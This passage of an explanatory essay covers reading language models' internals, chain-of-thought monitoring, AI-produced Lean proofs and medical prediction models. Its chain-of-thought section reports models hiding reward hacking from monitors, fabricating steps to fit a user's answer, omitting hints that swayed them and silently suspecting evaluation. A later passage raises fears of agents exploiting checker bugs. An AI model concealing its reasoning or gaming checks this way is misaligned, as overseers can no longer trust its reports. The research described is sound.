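To read a state, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into a probability for each token:

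lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

W is the model's own table for scoring tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared first, and "seven" appeared in later layers.

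The J-space is the part of the model's activity that a few of these word directions can represent. About 25 of the directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's state.

That small part has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Then they split the representation of a different sport into the part inside the J-space, which typically held 6 or 7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping in the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest, even though the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

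The model still relies heavily on information outside the J-space. When it continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the story took place. This resembles Polanyi's tacit knowledge, except that the model could put the knowledge into words once a question called for it. With the J-space contents removed, the model still wrote fluently and did well on multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at problems that required combining two facts internally.

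More than 90% of the variation lies outside the J-space, yet the autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variation from text. Both figures can be true because the J-space contains what the model is ready to output as single words, whereas a verbaliser can describe grammar or layout that the model uses but isn't ready to output. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be information of this kind, and existing grammatical terms describe a good deal of it.

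Neither figure gives the share of a model's knowledge that people could put into words. Variation measures how strong a signal is, and the J-space experiments show that a weak signal can matter a great deal. The lens also misses concepts that don't fit into a single token, and it might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some of its lists, and they don't know whether these are noise or something that people fail to recognise.

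### Reading the chain of thought

Many models now write out a chain of thought, the text of their intermediate reasoning, before they answer. A big advantage over an explanation written afterwards is that the model can use this text to work out its answer. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing each token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

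Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that models do use the text this way. Removing the J-space contents reduced performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The written steps apparently held information that the model would otherwise have kept in its internal state.

But a model can also make its written steps fit an answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said that he had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine but wrote that it was 0.8, which gives exactly 4 when multiplied by five. The researchers looked inside the network and saw that it had worked backwards from the user's answer.

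In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mention something that influenced their answers. They gave a model a question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

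These are poor results, but a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. In the same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on harmful tasks difficult enough to require written reasoning. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor, another model that read their reasoning, unless they had a lot of help. A chain of thought may therefore omit a simple influence on an answer but still reveal a complicated plan.

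The property that matters for oversight is monitorability, or how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. The text can omit a good deal and still be useful for this. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

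A test from 2026 shows what such a monitor can miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these the model never put the suspicion in writing. Some of these findings may be weak, because the same signs appeared in 4% of ordinary programming sessions, which the researchers took as a rough false-alarm rate. On one evaluation, a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it, because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and mostly missed the relevant ones.

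In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A decrease doesn't have to mean that a model is hiding anything. A more capable model may be able to do in its internal state what an earlier one had to write out, just as a good mathematician skips steps that a student needs. The effect on a monitor is the same in either case, since there is less to read. (Agents that exchange internal states instead of text would leave it nothing to read at all.)

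OpenAI's researchers suggested a partial remedy in December 2025. They found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model given more time to reason could sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it used more computation. This only works for tasks the smaller model can do, so it doesn't help with knowledge that only the largest model has.

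## Can a proof be trusted when no one understands it?

Readers of a model's chain of thought have to judge whether the written steps produced the answer. In mathematics, people can sometimes avoid that question, because a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, whatever its source. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced proofs of several famous conjectures. Mathematicians were soon sure that one of the proofs was correct, although nobody, including the man who released it, could explain why it works.

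### Maps and oranges

The older dispute was about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain an arrangement on the list. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that any map needing five colours and containing that arrangement could be replaced by a smaller map that also needed five. There is therefore no smallest map needing five colours, which means that no map needs five. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

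The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians could not survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, meaning no person could go through it and see that it holds. He thought they had accepted it on something closer to experimental evidence. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier addressed the fear of programming errors by rewriting the whole proof in a language that a small, well-tested program could check. But the proof still doesn't explain why four colours suffice, beyond showing that every case works.

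A similar case arose in 1998, when Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales then began a project to check the proof by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014.

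Even a person who understands a proof can doubt whether it is right. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, asked volunteers to check with a machine a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wasn't quite certain of it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) contrasts Scholze, who wanted to convince himself, with Hales, who wanted to convince the world.

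### Seventeen million lines

Scholze's volunteers used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove that computer code is correct. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proofs using basic logical axioms, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

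The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its general trend. If Riemann was right, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

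On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. A machine-written English version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable. He said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he acknowledged that his account of Claude's parts, which he took from a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

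Alpöge started from an idea that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Suppose someone can build a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at every solution, each repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most d/m solutions. Stepanov's method uses derivatives to produce the repeats, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out that the chain needed √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X.

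### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in that language. Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the theorem written in Lean say what mathematicians mean by it? Do the files compile? Do they really prove that theorem and not some other one? And does the proof pass only because of a bug in Lean's kernel? On 21 November the people who develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered them in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

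The formal statement is part of Mathlib, and Alpöge didn't write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. According to it, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a placeholder value at 1, where the sum is infinite. Nobody thinks ζ has a zero there, so a reader needs to know both Lean and number theory to see that the exception is harmless. The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll's project proved known results in the same theory, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in those proofs.

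Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof file, but the code could still prove the wrong thing. For example, a file somewhere in the 17 million lines might redefine ζ so that the hypothesis becomes trivial. Volunteers therefore wrote a short separate file that takes the statement directly from Mathlib, and two programs found that statement identical to the theorem in Alpöge's library.

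Kernel bugs became more worrying during 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people had discovered a small wave of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some feared that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof would look for a bug that let a false one through. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

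Independent checkers help because programmers working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran several on the day of the release. One called nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes. No checker rejected any part of the proof, but five of the 175,187 files exceeded another checker's step limit and passed only when Sutherland raised it, and an older version of con-leche couldn't handle one type of definition. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no extra assumptions or unproved steps.

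Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Although Claude also helped write the proof, the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever starts them, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs.

The communities' statement certifies only the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge's library contains four more theorems, including the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to ζ and are used to study the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Sutherland checked all five theorems, and so did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians sometimes use "Generalised Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about larger families of functions, which these checks don't cover.

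On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months, but that within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil had heard from several people who had used AI models to find problems. Hardly anyone doubts the 17-million-line proof, even though nobody can read it, while people could read Masullo's draft without knowing whether it was right. The comparison isn't fair, because Masullo hadn't finished.

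### A paper that Lean did not check

A certificate is less useful when people think it covers something it doesn't. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Freiberger (2026) explains in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether physically meaningful solutions always exist. OpenAI claimed that a solution can break down in finite time. Its agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the company published a written paper and a Lean proof.

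Mathematicians disagreed about whether the result answered the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. One likely reason is that OpenAI's result involves an outside force acting on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, but a fluid without one is the more natural case. Lean can't settle a disagreement like this because it checks only whether the code proves the statement someone typed in.

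*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports a different problem, that the arguments in OpenAI's written paper don't match those in its Lean code.

They show how this can happen with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

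The same thing can happen whenever an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it. That procedure doesn't reward the system for following the written argument, and if the argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it.

One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5, so it proves less. Both proofs sum an infinite series whose terms must shrink fast enough for the total to be finite. The terms shrink as the inverse third power of a frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth power in the code, and this faster decay requires the extra derivative. The paper and the code also use different methods to estimate the effect of the fluid's pressure, and they get different bounds.

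These differences could easily be harmless. One extra derivative hardly matters for a function that has infinitely many. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has checked the proof in the code and not the one in the paper, which mathematicians are trying to learn from. The paper would then be no more faithful to the checked proof than Claude's account of carrying the 1 was to its own arithmetic.

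Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. A system has to resolve a text's ambiguities to translate it, and they show that in the worst case this is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem. Their result covers all possible texts, so we can infer little from it about a particular paper. People can check a passage against its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though they found the work slow and delicate.

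### The October results

In October OpenAI released hundreds of further results at once, and reports differ on how many. The Next Web reported 722 manuscripts, but several manuscripts can concern one result. Understanding AI counted 706 significant results, while Quanta Magazine, according to Torres, counted 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. These last two probably differ on what counts as a separate result.

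It is also unclear how many of these results are right. When Buzzard published his four questions in November, he noted that nobody had yet tested many of the results for a changed statement or a kernel bug. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's summary of a Financial Times report, experts found impressive work among the manuscripts but also errors and unreadable text. One of the proofs simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. He was glad to have the problem solved, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the solution.

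OpenAI has withheld another proof, a 1,147-page one about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until it is released, outsiders cannot check it or learn from it.

### Shortening the proof and explaining it

Alpöge had expected others to simplify his proof, and they began within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof in two editions. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and it passed every test, including the comparison of statements. He had already begun a guide for human readers.

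| Version | Date in November 2026 | Length | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean library | 20 | about 17 million lines | all five theorems |
| Rewrite, readable edition | 25 | about 300,000 lines | all five theorems |
| Rewrite, compact edition | 25 | about 76,000 lines | all five theorems |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 | 265 pages | the Riemann Hypothesis, if thirteen unproved hypotheses hold |

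The original has about 220 times as many lines as the compact edition and about 57 times as many as the readable edition. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one but proves the same theorems, so line counts depend a good deal on how people write the code. The readable edition is the better comparison for someone who hopes to read the proof. The guide's 265 pages aren't comparable with either edition, or with Alpöge's 250,000 pages, because the guide covers only the zeta function and omits much of the argument.

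If a line holds ten words, someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute, the speed that Suzuki and Wang assumed, would need about 16 months for the original and about nine days for the readable edition. Nobody reads Lean that fast, but a specialist could manage nine days of reading. The length of the first proof was therefore a poor guide to how much a person would have to read. This is also a reason to be cautious about arguments based on the length of descriptions.

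A short proof can still be hard to understand, because Lean code has to justify each step but needn't explain why anyone would take it. Rubinstein's guide tries to give those reasons in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves using published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't prove the inequality itself. The guide's second draft also works through the simplest case in full.

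A reader of the guide can see how the end of the argument works and what the rest has to achieve, which is real progress for two days' work. But Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and Lean hasn't checked its text. The mismatch in OpenAI's paper is a good reason to compare each of the thirteen hypotheses with the code before relying on it.

The mathematician Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, treats understanding as a matter of degree. Torres reports that when three AI-assisted results were announced on 20 November, Tao ranked them by how "digested" they were. The first was a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down. The second was a readable but incomplete proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean,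 though it had passed the strictest known checks within a day.

By early December, nobody had published a full account of the proof for human readers, and the Clay Institute's $1 million prize for the Riemann Hypothesis remained unpaid. In *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, Datta (2026) expects Alpöge to have a claim to the prize once someone has translated the code into ordinary mathematics.

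### Having the answer

Some mathematicians were delighted just to know the answer. Shing-Tung Yau called the Riemann proof a great contribution, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破* (2026). He thinks mathematics may come to resemble physics and biology, where researchers often find a result first and work out the reasons later. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy had spent 40 years on a conjecture of his own before AI helped him settle it. He told the Financial Times that without AI he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

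A correct answer is also useful to people who can't follow the proof. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the condition that the generalised Riemann Hypothesis holds, and that condition has now been met for Dirichlet L-functions. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 method tests whether a number n is prime by trying a series of smaller numbers on it. If the hypothesis holds, any n that passes for every number up to 2(ln n)² is prime. For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 trials. A programmer who relies on this limit needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but doesn't need to understand the proof.

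Others think that an answer without a reason misses the purpose of mathematics. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Collas (2026) had argued in August, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only the residue. In a 1994 essay recalled in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston likewise measured success by whether people come to think more clearly about mathematics.

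Twenty-five Fields medallists, including Tao and Scholze, had made this case in an open letter on 11 September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They objected to companies using famous problems to measure their models, and to announcements that leave no time to identify new methods or credit earlier work. Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) notes that they didn't reject AI and accepted that it can improve research.

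Radziwiłł's criticism was accurate on the day of the release but may not stay accurate. The four-colour theorem is a discouraging precedent, because mathematicians still depend on a computer to prove it fifty years later, but that proof is long because it has so many separate cases. One number theorist told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past half-century. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls it in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it uses structures that people built. An argument made of concepts that specialists already know gives them much more to work with than a long list of cases. They also already know that the argument holds, so they won't spend years studying a mistake.

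The more serious worry in the letter is who will do this work. Mathematicians pass understanding on to one another, and students develop it partly by solving problems themselves. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao says the rush of results is hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work. If fewer people train as number theorists because machines prove the theorems first, the Riemann proof could remain unexplained for a long time, even with a Lean certificate of its correctness.

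The economist Filipe Campante is more hopeful. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, he describes an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Those who had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones came to trust the newspaper less but visited it more often, because reliable sources had become more valuable to them. He expects experts who can explain what an AI system has proved to become more valuable in the same way. The comparison works only as long as people explain proofs better than AI systems do, and Rubinstein already needed three AI systems to write his guide.

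### A question that fits on one line

Mathematicians could trust a proof they didn't understand because they had already agreed on what it had to prove. The Riemann Hypothesis is stated in one line of Mathlib, experts had examined that line before Alpöge's proof existed, and the rules for deriving a theorem from axioms are fixed. A person can check the statement and leave a computer to check the other 17 million lines.

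Outside mathematics, the closest case is software, for which de Moura first designed Lean. A programmer can sometimes state exactly what a program must do and then prove that the program does it. De Moura told Superinteressante that such a proof used to cost ten times as much as the program, so companies wrote them only for critical areas such as cryptography. AI is making the proofs much cheaper. Buzzard had planned to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and an AI system did it in 11 days. But somebody still has to specify what the program should do, and the proof is worth little if that specification is wrong.

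Scientists in most fields can't state their questions this way. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, points out that Copernicus's sun-centred model, with its circular orbits, at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one. An automatic check of predictions would have rejected the better theory. Astronomers kept working on it because of a kind of judgement nobody has managed to write down as a rule, and the evidence took decades or more to vindicate them. People who supervise AI systems mostly lack a formal test too. A doctor also can't write down a theorem whose proof would show that a drug will help a particular patient. She has to rely on how earlier patients fared, and then see what happens to this one.

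## What can scientists and doctors learn from models that predict without explaining?

A doctor can learn from a model's good record with earlier patients that a prediction is reliable, without learning what it depends on. For example, doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they had never learned to tell men's retinas from women's. A team at Google trained a network to tell them apart and published the results in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017).

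The network had an AUC of 0.97 both on 12,026 British patients and on 999 patients of an American eye-screening service. The AUC here is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect network would score 1.

The network could also estimate age from the retina to within about three years on average. For predicting heart attacks and similar events over the next five years, its AUC was 0.70, against 0.72 for a standard risk calculator, and combining the two still gave 0.72. The retina therefore contains much more information than doctors had realised, but the network didn't use it to predict these events better than they already could.

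### What gives the eye away

To find the cue, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of each photograph that mattered most to the prediction. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 of the maps from the predictions of sex, without knowing what was being predicted. They agreed that the maps highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases, and the blood vessels in 71%.

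These maps are weak evidence about the network that scored 0.97, because they came from smaller, less accurate networks that the researchers trained just to make them. A heat map also shows only location, so it can highlight the optic disc without showing whether the disc's size, colour or edge matters. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

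Nobody had replicated the result by June 2020, according to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter by Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020). Replications the next year had lower scores. In *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, Korot and colleagues' network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The area around the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was important to its predictions. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.80 with a mixed group of clinic patients. Networks can predict sex from a retina, but how well they do it depends on the patients and the training data, and they may not all use the same cue.

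Yamashita and colleagues measured known features of the eye, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the vessels, and combined them to predict sex with an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* lists a more oval disc in women among the differences between the sexes. But the team had tested about 40 measurements on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences they found could be due to chance.

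A group at the University of British Columbia avoided this problem in 2023. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated the network only as a source of guesses:

1. They trained a network on several thousand photographs of healthy eyes. It was much weaker than Google's, with an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another.
2. They studied its heat maps, and also photographs that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures the researchers wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.
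3. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed between the sexes as expected.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. Five held up. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around men's optic discs was darker.

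They then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists looked at pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked out the man's 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The lesson lasted about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with the answers, on which they scored 74%. Afterwards, without being told the answers, they did significantly better than before the lesson.

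The AUC measures how often the network would pick the man from a pair, so the ophthalmologists' 74% in practice is comparable with the network's 0.66 to 0.73. They had roughly caught up with the network that inspired the lesson. This result is also cleaner than the chess grandmasters' improvement, because the right answers came from patients' records rather than from the machine. But as in the chess study, every participant got both the explanation and the practice, so we can't tell whether knowing the five features helped more than practising with the answers alone would have.

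Later work has identified some real differences and taught people to use them, but Google's network may not have relied on them. That network was trained on about 1.8 million images, while models in studies with fewer than 4,000 images have scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Google's network may combine many faint differences that no one has listed.

### Race in an X-ray

Researchers have made less progress with the second case. Radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and medicine knows of no sign to look for. Yet Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found in *Reading Race* that ordinary networks easily learn to do it. (The 2022 journal version lists Judy Gichoya first, and people usually cite it under her name.) The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one.

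Neural networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. The AUC stayed at 0.96 or above when networks trained on one hospital's images were tested on another's. They also succeeded with CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and patients' recorded diseases at most 0.61. Black people have denser bones on average, so the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the images to hide bone density, but the networks still scored 0.94 or more. Age and sex made no difference.

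They then damaged the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the networks still did well. Shrinking the image to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and networks still did better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels. Blacking out any one ninth of the image hardly changed the results, and a network that saw only one ninth reached an AUC of up to 0.88 at telling white patients from others.

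Banerjee and colleagues concluded that they couldn't isolate the cue. It may lie in the overall pattern of light and dark, since an image of sixteen squares can hold little else. That pattern depends partly on how technicians take and process X-rays. The researchers thought technical factors couldn't explain everything, because the networks worked across hospitals and because, within some hospitals, all patients had gone through the same rooms and procedures. In 2024 William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute reported that technical settings influence the networks' guesses about race. These settings are probably part of the answer, but no one seems to have found the rest or taught radiologists to see it.

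### An error that looks like any other

One danger of training a network to find disease is that it might also learn to detect a patient's race and use it in its diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal numbers. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86.

This probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to diagnose anyone. Banerjee and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they say that networks are likely to use such cues in their decisions. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues provided better evidence in 2024. They found that networks whose internal numbers contained more information about race, sex and age tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the networks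 were using the information as a shortcut.

Suppose a network misses 10 of every 100 cases of pneumonia in white patients and 20 of every 100 in Black patients. A radiologist who rereads the X-rays might catch all 30 misses. But each would look like an ordinary mistake, because she can't see a patient's race in an X-ray and usually has no record of it. If a network relied on something she could see, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the film, she might notice that the mistakes were linked to the label.

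Her hospital can still discover the problem by counting errors separately for each racial group. This check doesn't require understanding the model, so it works even if nobody ever finds the cue. But somebody has to think to check race, and the hospital has to have recorded it. An invisible cue that matched no category in the records would be much harder to catch.

Another solution would be to remove the cue that the networks use to read race from medical images, but no one has been able to find it. Banerjee and colleagues could suppress the networks' ability to read race only by damaging the images so badly that they would be useless for diagnosis. They recommend watching for unequal results and training networks to make the results more equal.

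### Orbits without gravity

In both medical cases, the images contained a cue, even if it was hard to find. Scientists often hope for more than a cue. When a network predicts a system well, they hope it has learned the law that governs the system, and that they can extract that law from the network.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this hope on planetary orbits, which follow a well-known law. They simulated planets' paths in a very large number of solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict where each planet would go next. It very accurately predicted paths that were not in its training data.

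In the simulation, the planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, so anyone who knows the law can work out the force on a planet from the masses and the distance. The researchers therefore gave the trained model a few examples with the forces filled in, trained it a little further, and had it predict the forces in other cases. If its knowledge of orbits had been built around something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict those forces correctly.

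The model predicted forces poorly. To find the law its predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The model seemed to have learned many local rules of thumb that together predict orbits well.

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in the early seventeenth century and could predict their positions well, decades before Newton explained why the paths were elliptical. But Kepler's description was short and general, and nobody has extracted one like it from this model.

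The experiment shows that a model can predict well without containing the general law behind what it predicts, so there may be no law for scientists to extract. Networks may still be able to learn such laws. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues trained transformers on orbits with a few changes to the setup. When they gave the model only the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a planet's whole past, and it came to represent something like Newton's forces.

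An earlier success relied on much more help. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the real solar system, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation from it. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), the philosopher of science Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the team had designed some parts of the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

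Both teams also knew what they were looking for. A biologist whose network predicts disease has no equivalent of Newton's law to check it against, so she can't easily tell whether a strange formula is a discovery or a sign that the network has learned no general rule.

### A clue in the blood

Looking inside a model can still produce an idea worth testing. In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for brain disease, announced such an idea about Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on the short pieces of DNA that dying cells shed into the blood and on the chemical tags attached to them. Pleiades could help tell the blood samples of Alzheimer's patients from those of other people.

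The researchers found that the predictions depended heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but the companies described it as a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's. They then built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length and reported that it generalized to a separate group of patients better than one based on previously known markers.

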